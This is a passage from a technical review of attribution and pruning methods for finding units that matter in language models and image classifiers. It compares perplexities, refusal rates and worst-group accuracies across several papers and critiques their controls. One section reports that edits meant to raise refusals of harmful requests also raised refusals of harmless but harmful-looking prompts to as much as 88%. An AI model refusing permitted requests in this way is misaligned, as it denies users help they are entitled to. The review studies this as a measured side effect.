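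They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity above 128,000 is worse than uniform guessing. The unedited model had a perplexity of 10.6.

| Ranking | Bottom 5% removed | Bottom 30% removed | Top 5% removed | Top 30% removed |
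|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,647 | 762,000 | 101 | 645,000 |
| Mean absolute weight | 91,800 | 1,050,000 | 21,800 | 2,030,000 |
| Wanda | 77,800 | 360,000 | 38,100 | 976,000 |
| Mean activation | 4,175 | 140,000 | 715,000 | 931,000 |
| LRP | 71 | 830 | 611,000 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.3 | 98 | 653,000 | 1,400,000 |
| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 12.6 | 66 | 3,260,000 | 1,540,000 |

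Removing the top 30% destroys the model under every ranking, including the random one. The gap between 2 million for weight size and 8 million for LRP means little, since both models are worse than guessing. Nearly all the useful differences are at the bottom of the rankings, so the experiment mainly shows which rows a model can do without and is less useful for comparing top-ranked units.

Weight size did very badly at the bottom of the ranking. Removing the 5% of rows with the smallest weights was worse than removing random rows or the 5% with the largest weights. Chance differences can be large at this level. The two perplexities for removing a random 5% are 5,647 and 101, even though each is an average over three draws. But weight size failed consistently. With 30% of rows removed, perplexity was above 48,000 in all five models when rows were ranked by weight size, and below 1,000 in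 all five under each of the three attribution rankings.

Removing 30% of the rows badly damaged the model, even with the best ranking. Average accuracy on eight language tasks fell from 67% to 39% with the combined ranking, compared with 32% for random rows. With LRP it fell to 29%, despite LRP's large advantage in perplexity. With 10% removed, integrated gradients kept accuracy at 58%, while LRP was still close to random.

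### Choosing the right layers

On Llama-3.1-8B, weight size and attribution rank the rows in partly opposite orders. Weight size has a Spearman correlation of −0.30 with LRP and −0.35 with integrated gradients, while the two attribution scores correlate at 0.65 with each other. The bottom 30% of rows by weight size and by LRP have a Jaccard index of 0.075 in both the attention and the feed-forward matrices, less than half the value expected by chance. The index for LRP and integrated gradients is about 0.5, so they share about two thirds of their bottom rows. On Qwen3-8B, weight size has almost no correlation with either attribution score (0.04 and 0.00).

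The negative correlation may come from differences between blocks. Eswar and colleagues plotted the average score in each block and found that weight size rises towards the end of the model, whereas attribution scores are highest in the early and middle blocks. The rows with the smallest weights are therefore mostly in the blocks with the highest attribution scores, which could make the overall correlation negative even if the two rankings agreed within every block.

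To separate layers from rows, Eswar and colleagues counted how many rows each attribution ranking removed from each layer and then removed the same number at random. These are the perplexities at 30%:

| Rows removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom rows by LRP | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows, same number per layer as LRP | 459 | 649 |
| Bottom rows by integrated gradients | 98 | 229 |
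| Random rows, same number per layer as integrated gradients | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Random rows from the whole model | 762,000 | 7,190,000 |

Knowing how many rows to take from each layer accounts for most of the improvement over random removal. Integrated gradients also picked better rows within the layers. LRP did not, since removing random rows from the same layers did slightly less damage in both models than removing the rows LRP picked. Eswar and colleagues rightly conclude that the choice of layers can't explain the success of the combined ranking, but by their own figures it can explain the success of LRP.

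There is no such control for weight size, so its failure might also come entirely from how it distributes removals across layers. One could test this by ranking the rows by weight size within each matrix and removing as many from each as integrated gradients did. If the result were much better than 1,301, weight size would be informative within layers.

Set size complicates another of their results. Removing the rows that only LRP puts in the bottom 30% gave a perplexity of 28, compared with 66 for removing the bottom 30% by the combined ranking. Eswar and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreements between the two methods are especially informative. But if the two methods' bottom 30% sets share two thirds of their rows, the LRP-only rows are just 10% of the model, and removing 10% by the combined ranking gives a lower perplexity of 16. Comparing 28 with 66 is fair only if they added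 enough rows to the LRP-only set to bring it up to 30%.

### A stable ranking can still be wrong

To check their rankings, Eswar and colleagues compared rankings from 8 passages with rankings from all 128.

| Ranking | Correlation between 8 and 128 passages | Perplexity, bottom 30% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,000 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 140,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
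| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 0.945 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

Wanda gives almost the same ranking every time, probably because the fixed weights dominate its score. Weight size uses no data, so its ranking never changes. The three attribution rankings change more and work much better.

The same caution applies to the earlier suggestion to compare gradient rankings from two halves of the 56 waterbirds on land. High overlap would rule out one kind of noise, but researchers would still have to remove the channels to find out whether they matter.

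### Gradients, with and without activations

Shilov and colleagues used their scores to search for small groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses together. For each prompt, they took the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer at the last token. They linked neurons that often appeared together and divided the resulting network into groups. A group "explains" a prompt if it passes three tests within some set of layers:

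- Removing the group clearly changes the predicted next token.
- Keeping the group and removing the other feed-forward neurons in those layers barely changes the prediction. The test also keeps a few neurons that rank near the top on more than a fifth of all prompts.
- Removing the group along with those other neurons clearly changes the prediction, so the layers do matter for this prompt.

They repeated the search with eight scores and measured what share of about 852,000 prompts the first 10,000 groups explained.

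| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation times gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation times gradient, for the token that actually follows | 8.88% |
| Activation times gradient, for the margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation times the norm of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
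| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

Every score that used a gradient beat every score that didn't. Using the activation as well as the gradient raised coverage from 6.31% to 9.94%, which fits the earlier argument that the weight-times-gradient score estimates the effect of removal better than the gradient norm does. Multiplying the activation by the norm of the output weights added only 0.02 percentage points.

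The best score doesn't change when someone scales a neuron's up-projection against its down-projection, while the gradient alone and the activation alone do. This invariance isn't enough to explain why the best score wins, because activation times output norm has it too and did poorly.

Shilov and colleagues also made a control by taking the groups from their best score and swapping neurons between them within the same layer. This preserves the layers, the group sizes and the number of times each neuron appears. The shuffled groups explained 2.91% of the prompts, slightly more than the groups from any activation-only score. However, the percentages measure the whole search procedure, so a score can also get a lower percentage because the grouping step works poorly with it.

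One of the strong cases of localisation the search found is a set of six neurons, spread over six layers, that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured changes in the prediction by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and grows as they differ more. On random prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Keeping only the six neurons and four generally active ones, and removing the rest of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053.

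Removing any one of the six neurons hardly mattered, even with most of the other neurons in those layers already gone. The average divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the two most important neurons raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. A test that removes one unit at a time would have missed this group. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, a single neuron was critical.

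These are mostly frequent behaviours, such as grammar, formatting and common phrases, and frequent use may be why the model has a few neurons devoted to them, as Shilov and colleagues suggest. If so, such groups are less likely to be found for rare examples. The groups that Shilov and colleagues found also leave about 90% of prompts unexplained.

### Rows that matter for one kind of prompt

Eswar and colleagues also looked for rows tied to a particular subset of prompts, which is closer to the problem of the rare birds. They used versions of the models trained to follow instructions, and pairs of harmful and benign prompts on similar subjects. They aimed to make the models refuse more of the harmful requests by removing rows that make compliance more likely.

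They first measured how strongly the model leaned towards words that open a refusal compared with words that open a compliant answer. LRP or integrated gradients then showed how much each row pushed towards compliance. The final score of a row was

rank on harmful prompts − rank on benign prompts − λ × rank on ordinary text.

Subtracting benign prompts removes rows that promote compliance everywhere, and the last term protects rows needed for ordinary language. The gradient norm on waterbirds lacks this kind of comparison between groups.

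With no rows removed, Llama-3.1-8B refused 2% to 49% of the harmful test prompts, depending on the category. The table shows the refusal rates after removing the rows chosen with LRP and after removing the same number of random rows from each layer.

| Category | Rows removed | Refusals, LRP rows | Refusals, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult | 1% | 50% | 4% |
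| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

The figures for random rows are averages of three draws. Eswar and colleagues chose the best of 36 settings for the LRP rows and tested the random rows only at that setting. This favours LRP, but neighbouring settings usually came within 10 to 20 points of the best one, and the gaps in the table are at least 46 points.

A more serious problem is that removing random rows probably did more general damage, because nothing protected the rows needed for ordinary text. In the earlier tests, removing a random 10% of rows raised perplexity to more than 20,000, and a model that damaged can hardly write a refusal. The near-zero figures for the medical and legal categories are therefore weak evidence about which rows matter.

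The results for hate and crime are more convincing. In a separate comparison, removing a random 2% of rows raised perplexity to 32, while removing the LRP rows left it at 13. Removing the LRP rows disrupted the model less but still produced far more refusals. Fragility alone can't easily explain this, because there is no particular reason to expect random damage to cause coherent refusals. A stricter control would remove random rows that are as important for ordinary text as the LRP rows.

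The selected rows also affect how the model handles harmless requests. For hate and crime, the edited model refused at most 8% of the matched benign prompts. But on a separate test of harmless prompts that look harmful, refusals rose from about 30% to between 57% and 88% across the attribution edits. The edits for hate and crime also lowered the model's score on a school mathematics test by 22 to 34 points, from 51% before editing.

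The number of rows is also large. Two per cent of the rows is about 27,500, and the smallest successful edits, which used integrated gradients, removed about 6,900. The same shares of ResNet-50 would be about 130 to 530 channels, rather than three.

### Different rows, similar results

Both attribution methods made the models refuse more, even though they picked mostly different rows. The Jaccard index of their top 1% was between 0.03 and 0.06 in every model and category, so they shared about 6% to 11% of these rows. The index between LRP's rows and random rows was about 0.005. For hate on Llama-3.1-8B, both methods reached refusal rates above 80%. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows can produce refusal, but do not claim that any of these sets is necessary.

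The overlap in neurons could be larger than the overlap in rows. If LRP selects a neuron's gate row and integrated gradients select its up-projection row, removing either row removes the same neuron, but the Jaccard index counts the rows as different. This matters because 78% of LRP's top rows on Llama-3.1-8B are gate or up-projection rows. But the methods favour different depths. For hate, LRP took 44% of its top rows from the last third of the model, and integrated gradients took 40% from the first third. Counting shared neurons instead of rows would show how different the sets are.

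For the bird classifier, this means similar effects from the weight-norm and gradient-norm channels are weak evidence that the two rankings found the same channels. Even if both rankings found channels that matter, others might matter just as much.

The better method also depends on the model. Integrated gradients produced more refusals in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller Llama models, but the methods were about even on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

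### Scores without a sign

The weight norm and the gradient norm are both unsigned, so they can rank a unit first without showing whether removing it would help or harm. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) had this problem in *Fairness Pruning* when looking for neurons behind demographic bias. They scored each neuron by the average absolute difference in its output between paired prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "Christian" and "Muslim". They then removed up to 40 neurons from small language models.

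Their main test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Some questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that one can't tell, and others contain the information needed to answer. A positive score means that the model leans towards the stereotype. These are the scores on religion after removing the neurons selected for religion:

| Model | Neurons removed | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
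|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Removing five neurons from the smaller model lowered bias on ambiguous questions but raised it on clear ones, while removing 40 raised it on both. Martra and colleagues attribute this to the neurons being listed without regard to sign. The list therefore mixes neurons that strengthen the stereotype with neurons that weaken it, and they argue that the total effect depends on which are included.

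That explanation is plausible, but the changes are small. All the scores for ambiguous questions are multiples of 1/600, which fits a test of 600 questions scored as stereotyped answers minus opposite ones, divided by 600. If that is how the test was scored, five answers changing from stereotyped to the opposite could produce the fall from 5.33% to 3.67%. Martra and colleagues also point out that the two overall bias scores moved in opposite directions in six of eight experiments on the smaller model. If the directions were random and independent, this would happen in six or more experiments about 14% of the time.

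They don't report removing random neurons. The closest thing to a control is in their Spanish tests of another model, Salamandra-2B, where removing five neurons selected for *age* moved the ambiguous religion score from −9.72% to −14.81%. That change is larger than all but one of those in the table, which suggests that much of the effect isn't specific to the selected attribute.

The overlap between their lists supports the same conclusion. In the Llama models, the top 1% of neurons for two attributes have a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.32. For sets of equal size, this means that 34% to 49% of the neurons are shared, compared with 1% by chance. Martra and colleagues instead read the index as showing that most neurons are unique to one attribute.

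One proposal is to add a sign to the score by using pairs in which one prompt is known to produce the biased response. The sign of the activation difference would not be enough on its own, because a higher activation can lead later layers to favour either answer. Attribution patching accounts for this by multiplying the difference by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that activation.

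A signed score can still select harmful units if it measures support for whatever answer the model gives. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) applied integrated gradients to gate rows to measure how much each neuron supported the model's preferred answer on ten questions. They then removed the *highest*-scoring neurons from one layer, choosing the layer and the share of neurons by accuracy on the same small sample. On separate test questions, accuracy rose for all 18 combinations of three models and six tasks. Llama-3.1-8B went from 75.2% to 82.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 63.5% to 66.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

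Their random control hardly changed accuracy, which stayed the same to two decimal places in 12 of the 18 cases. That is surprisingly stable if the control removed at least 5% of a layer, or about 700 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, but the main text doesn't give the number removed. It also doesn't state whether they searched for the best layer and share when removing random neurons. If they didn't, some of the advantage over the control could come from choosing where to prune.

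The gains could come from a general shift in the model's answers rather than the removal of faulty knowledge. If a model answers "yes" too often, removing neurons that favour "yes" moves every answer towards "no" and can raise accuracy. A similar uniform shift could explain part of the Waterbirds results. Measuring accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and "no" would show whether this happened.

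## Using the rankings to improve accuracy on rare groups

You et al. also use the two rankings to train better networks. They reason that if a few units store what a network has memorized about rare pictures, training the network to work without those units should improve its accuracy on new rare pictures. Their method raised worst-group accuracy by 6 to 24 points, but it also changed the training loss, so the choice of units may explain little of the gain.

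### Training against a masked copy

The method works as follows:

1. Use standard training for 40 epochs.
2. At the start of each later epoch, copy the network and set the copy's top 0.01% of units to zero, by weight norm or by gradient norm. The gradient comes from the high-loss pictures described earlier.
3. Make two random variations of each training picture by cropping, flipping, rotating and distorting it. Give one to the full network and the other to the masked copy.
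4. Train the full network so that its features for a picture agree with the copy's, and so that its predictions match the labels. The copy shares all of its unmasked weights with the full network, so the two change together.
5. After 20 such epochs, keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

The copy is used only to help with training, and the final network keeps all its units. Group labels are necessary for the last step but not for the ranking.

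The loss has two parts:

loss = *L*(contrast) + λ *L*(label)

*L*(contrast) = −log [ exp(sim(*r*, *r*⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(*r*, *r*ₖ)/τ) ]

*r* is the full network's feature vector for a picture, *r*⁺ is the masked copy's vector for the same picture, and the *r*ₖ come from other pictures in the batch. The usual version of this loss also includes *r*⁺ in the sum. The function sim is the cosine similarity, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. *L*(label) is the squared distance between the network's outputs and the correct answer, coded as 1 for the right class and 0 for the other. The default λ is 0.2.

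For example, suppose τ is 0.5 and the batch contains two other pictures, each with a similarity of 0.1 to *r*. If the full network and the copy agree closely, with a similarity of 0.9, the contrast loss is 0.34. If masking lowers the similarity to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.64. Pictures that depend more on the masked units therefore have more influence on training. You et al. expect these to be mostly rare pictures, which would then get extra weight without anyone labelling them.

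As a precedent for this idea, *Self-Damaging Contrastive Learning* (2021) proposes finding rare examples in unlabelled data by using the earlier finding that pruned networks forget them most easily. But pruning usually removes the smallest weights, whereas You and colleagues mask the largest. Rare pictures could also get this extra weight in training without having any special units, if the network's output on them is easier to disturb.

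### Gains over standard training

These are the worst-group test accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations over ten random seeds.

| Network and dataset | Standard training | Masked by gradient norm | Masked by weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0 ± 0.45 | 77.3 ± 4.91 | 80.9 ± 4.36 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0 ± 1.25 | 57.8 ± 3.58 | 55.6 ± 2.01 |
| ViT-Small, Waterbirds | 52.7 ± 2.79 | 69.6 ± 5.52 | 76.5 ± 5.74 |
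| ViT-Small, CelebA | 47.2 ± 1.59 | 56.7 ± 3.74 | 52.8 ± 1.32 |

The weight norm did better on Waterbirds and the gradient norm did better on CelebA, in both architectures. To check whether a gap between the two norms' results exceeds the variation between seeds, one can divide it by its standard error, √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/10), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two standard deviations. A gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

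| Network and dataset | Gradient norm minus standard | Weight norm minus standard | Weight norm minus gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 13.3 (8.5 errors) | 16.9 (12.2) | 3.6 (1.7) |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 10.8 (9.0) | 8.6 (11.5) | −2.2 (1.7) |
| ViT-Small, Waterbirds | 16.9 (8.6) | 23.8 (11.8) | 6.9 (2.7) |
| ViT-Small, CelebA | 9.5 (7.4) | 5.6 (8.6) | −3.9 (3.1) |

All eight gains over standard training are far larger than the noise, but the difference between the rankings is clear only for ViT-Small. The weight norm's lead on Waterbirds could also come from tuning, because You et al. compared loss functions, loss weights and training lengths on that dataset while masking by weight norm.

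### Changing the settings

You et al. varied the share of units masked in a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. The last column shows results when they masked the given share by each criterion at the same time. Standard training reached 64.02%.

| Share masked | Gradient norm | Weight norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 76.64% | 80.89% | 77.26% |
| 0.1% | 77.26% | 79.91% | 77.57% |
| 1% | 71.50% | 69.00% | 69.22% |
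| 10% | 0.04% | 73.83% | 0.18% |

Combining the criteria was no better than using the weight norm alone. Masking 10% of the units by gradient norm reduced accuracy to 0.04%, which matches one correct answer on the test set's 2,255 landbirds on water. Masking the same share by weight norm beat standard training by almost 10 points. One possible reason is that weight norms change slowly, so the masked units stay mostly the same from epoch to epoch, while a gradient computed on 128 randomly drawn pictures can select different units each time. With 10% of the units masked, the full network would then have to imitate a badly damaged copy that keeps changing.

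Other settings mattered too:

| Setting | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Masking starts after epoch 30, 40, 50 or 60 | 65.89%, 80.89%, 73.68%, 76.23% |
| 10, 20 or 30 epochs of masking | 54.98%, 80.89%, 80.89% |
| Label-loss weight λ of 0.01, 0.2, 1 or 10 | 65.26%, 80.89%, 72.43%, 59.97% |

As reported earlier, the gradient's source made little difference at the default share. But with 0.02% masked, gradients from minority pictures gave 65.89%, compared with 78.50% for gradients from all high-loss pictures. Knowing which pictures are rare therefore didn't help the gradient ranking, which is surprising if the ranking works by finding units that serve the rare groups.

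Most of these comparisons are too noisy to interpret, because they appear to come from single runs. Of the 22 different accuracies in the ablation tables, 17 match a whole number of correct answers out of the 642 waterbirds on land in the test set, which a random figure would do only about 6% of the time. The other five match a whole number out of the 2,255 landbirds on water. Averages over ten runs would rarely fit so well. With a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points per run, two single runs have to differ by about 13 points before the difference can be distinguished from noise. The collapse at 10% and the failure after only 10 epochs of masking involve larger differences than that, but the differences between 0.01% and 0.1% are much smaller.

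The same check casts doubt on the main results. For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the three reported means match the single-run figures of 64.02%, 77.26% and 80.89% after rounding, and the 77.26% for the gradient norm comes from masking 0.1% of the units instead of 0.01%. If all the means in the main table were single runs, every gain over standard training would still exceed two standard deviations, but no difference between the two rankings would reach one.

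### Does the gain come from the chosen units?

You and colleagues see the gain as further support for their account of memorization. But their ablations don't include masking random units or leaving the copy unmasked. Even without a mask, the method would train the network to give similar features for two variations of a picture and would use the squared-error loss, either of which might help the rare groups.

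The choice of label loss alone seems to matter a lot. Replacing squared error with cross-entropy lowered worst-group accuracy to 71.34%, which removed more than half of the 16.87-point gain. With 0.1% of the units masked, the same change lowered accuracy by only 2.65 points. These are again single runs, so it is uncertain how much of the gain comes from the loss.

Masking 0.01% of the units, perhaps three channels, may also not change the copy much. In the earlier removal experiments, zeroing the top one to three channels by weight norm changed test accuracy on either rare group by at most 2.48 points. Most of the disagreement between the full network and its copy could therefore come from the random variations of the picture. Masking has larger effects on training pictures, which are used here, but it still changed the answer for only a minority of the rare birds.

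Gains of this size don't require choosing units. Kumar reached 80.8% on Waterbirds by rebalancing the training data, and DFR did even better in the FairDropout comparison by retraining only the final layer. You et al. also show heat maps in which the network's attention moves from the background to the bird after fine-tuning. That is a welcome change, but any method that made the network rely less on the background could produce it.

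One could isolate the effect of the ranking by comparing the top-ranked mask with a random mask from the same layers, an unmasked copy, and further training with squared error alone. With ten seeds for each version and a standard deviation of 5 points, this comparison would usually detect a difference of 7 points or more.

### Suppressing units that are active during errors

*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) includes one of these missing controls. The method works on the numbers that the network passes to its final layer. In ResNet-50 there are 2,048 of them, each the average output of one channel in the last block. For each number *i* and class *y*, Zheng and colleagues compute

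δ(*i*, *y*) = median activity on misclassified pictures − median activity on correctly classified pictures,

where all the pictures belong to class *y*. If δ is positive for any class, they set that number to zero for every picture and retrain the final layer on class-balanced batches. They repeat the selection and retraining several times.

Suppose a channel responds to trees. Among waterbirds, its median activity is 0.9 on the pictures the network misclassifies, many of which show birds on land, and 0.3 on those it gets right. Then δ is 0.6, and the method suppresses the channel. Unlike the two norms, δ can be negative. The method selects channels only by the sign of δ, so multiplying a channel's output by a positive number doesn't change which channels are suppressed.

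The method needs class labels but no group labels, even for choosing the final network. Zheng and colleagues make that choice by preferring networks with a high sum of the absolute values of δ. These are their worst-group accuracies in per cent. CivilComments is a collection of online comments to classify as toxic or not, with mentions of demographic groups as the spurious attribute.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
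|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Final layer retrained, nothing suppressed | 82.7 | 53.9 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Suppression chosen on training data | 78.0 | 58.5 | 42.0 | 80.0 |
| Suppression chosen on validation data | 92.2 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 82.4 |

Comparing the second and fourth rows isolates the effect of suppression. Suppression added 29.2 points on CelebA and about 9 on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but less than 1 on CivilComments, where retraining alone accounted for nearly all the improvement. This is better evidence than the masking experiments that the chosen units matter. A control that suppresses an equal number of random units would make it stronger still, because having fewer inputs could itself change what the final layer learns.

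The third row gives a reason to doubt the gradient norm as You and colleagues compute it, on training pictures. When Zheng and colleagues used the training data to choose units, suppressing those units gave worse results than suppressing nothing on three of the four datasets. They suggest that the network has already memorized patterns in those pictures, so its errors on them are a poorer guide to its errors on new ones. The validation data may also contain more useful examples. The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, so the method has many rare birds to learn from even without group labels. CelebA lacks this advantage, since only about 1% of its validation pictures show blond men, yet it had the largest gain.

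Partial suppression didn't work. In a version of the CelebA experiment that used half the validation set for selection and half for retraining, full suppression gave 87.3%. Multiplying the chosen activations by 0.2 gave 71.5%, slightly less than the 73.0% from leaving them alone. The final layer can undo a factor of 0.2 by making the corresponding weights five times larger, but it can't recover activations that have been set to zero. Full suppression also lowered average accuracy from 93.9% to 90.3%.

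### Learning which filters to remove

De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, let training decide which units to remove. Their method, BISE, freezes all the network's weights and attaches an on/off gate to each filter's output. Each gate has one adjustable number *m*, and the filter stays on if *m* is at least zero. A switch has no useful slope, so they substitute the slope of a smooth function when they compute gradients for *m*. They adjust all the gates together to reduce

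balanced label loss + γ × (information about the spurious attribute in the features).

The balanced loss weights each group inversely to its size. For the other term, a second classifier predicts the spurious attribute, such as gender, from the network's features, and the gates learn to make this prediction harder.

Molchanov and colleagues used the slope of the loss with respect to a channel's open gate to predict the effect of removing that channel. De Moura Matos and colleagues effectively recompute this score on balanced data after every change, so it accounts for the filters already switched off. This search is much more thorough than sorting the filters once by weight norm or gradient norm.

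On CelebA, BISE raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on a balanced test set from 76.5% to 89.7% without changing any weights, and to 91.8% with further training. These are average accuracies, so they aren't comparable with the worst-group figures above. On CivilComments, BISE raised worst-group accuracy from 59.6% to 80.4% with a validation set to choose the best gates, but only to 67.9% without one.

These results show that a network trained in the standard way can contain a less biased subnetwork. They don't show that the bias comes from a few units, because BISE removed about two thirds of the ResNet-18's parameters on CelebA, and many of the removed filters may have had nothing to do with gender. Choosing thousands of gates to fit balanced data is also a form of training, so the remaining filters may be a combination that happens to work well.

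Much of the improvement comes from the balanced loss. De Moura Matos and colleagues tested balancing and the information term separately and together on BiasedMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose background colour usually matches the digit. The original network had 88.9% accuracy. Learning the gates raised this to 91.9% with neither, 91.1% with the information term alone, 96.0% with balancing alone, and 96.1% with both.

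They also pruned the same kind of network by weight norm and at random. Random pruning quickly lowered accuracy, while pruning by weight norm lowered it more slowly but never improved on the original network. So the weight norm helped preserve what the network already did, including its bias, but didn't help find a better subnetwork. Pruning by weight norm normally removes the filters with the smallest norms, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of masking the largest ones.

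The three methods need different information about the groups:

| Method | Which units it masks or removes | Group labels for training | Group labels for choosing the final network |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Largest weight or gradient norm | No | Yes |
| NeuronTune | More active on errors than on correct answers | No | No |
| BISE | Those with a closed gate after training | Yes | No, but the best gates come from an unbiased validation set |

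BISE can also work with guessed labels. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained a second network on CelebA for one epoch, so that it learned mainly the easy spurious pattern, and used its predictions in place of the gender labels. Accuracy on the balanced test set was 87.5%, about 2 points lower than with the true labels.

### When rare examples are very scarce

All three methods rely on rare examples somewhere, whether to rank the units, to train the gates or to choose the final network. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested what happens to other correction methods when there are hardly any. In most of their experiments, they used 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures, with only 8 and 2 in each rare group. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and then tried to correct it in five ways:

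- DFR again retrains the final layer, here on equal numbers of training pictures from each group.
- Group DRO continues training with more weight on the groups that have the highest loss.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that represents the spurious attribute and removes it.
- RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty for being sensitive to that direction.
- CFKD generates altered pictures that change the network's answer. A teacher checks them, and those where the true class has not changed go into the training set.

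These are the worst-group accuracies for recognising blond hair in CelebA. In the first column, only blond men are rare. In the second, non-blond women are rare as well.

| Correction | One rare group | Two rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 38.2% |
| DFR | 41.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 43.0% | 39.4% |
| P-ClArC | 55.8% | 38.8% |
| RR-ClArC | 66.1% | 55.8% |
| CFKD | 67.9% | 52.1% |

DFR and Group DRO barely helped. The smallest test group has only 165 pictures, so changes of a few points mean little. Zheng and colleagues list 87.0% for DFR with the full CelebA dataset and an ImageNet-trained network. CFKD gave the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine settings that Delzer and Bender tested. But its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so CFKD had information the other methods lacked.

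DFR failed partly because the uncorrected networks already classified their 8 rare training pictures correctly, so the loss was almost zero and retraining had little to correct. The same problem would affect a gradient ranking computed on those pictures. Delzer and Bender didn't test any method that ranks units by weight norm or gradient norm. Their CelebA networks would suit such a test well, because the networks had memorized the whole training set and still did poorly on new blond men.

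Choosing the final network is just as difficult. With two validation pictures in a rare group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If 20 versions of a network each have a true accuracy of 50% on that group, about five will score 100% by luck. Delzer and Bender found that validation accuracy consistently overestimated test accuracy, and that for P-ClArC on CelebA with one rare group, choosing by validation accuracy also led to the wrong layer for the correction.

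Larger validation sets reduce this problem but don't remove it. According to the slides by You and colleagues, the full CelebA validation set has 182 blond men. At an accuracy of 57%, the standard error is about 3.7 points, which is more than the difference in accuracy between their two rankings on ResNet-50. Choosing the best of 20 epochs on so few pictures will sometimes pick a network that scored well by chance instead of a better one.
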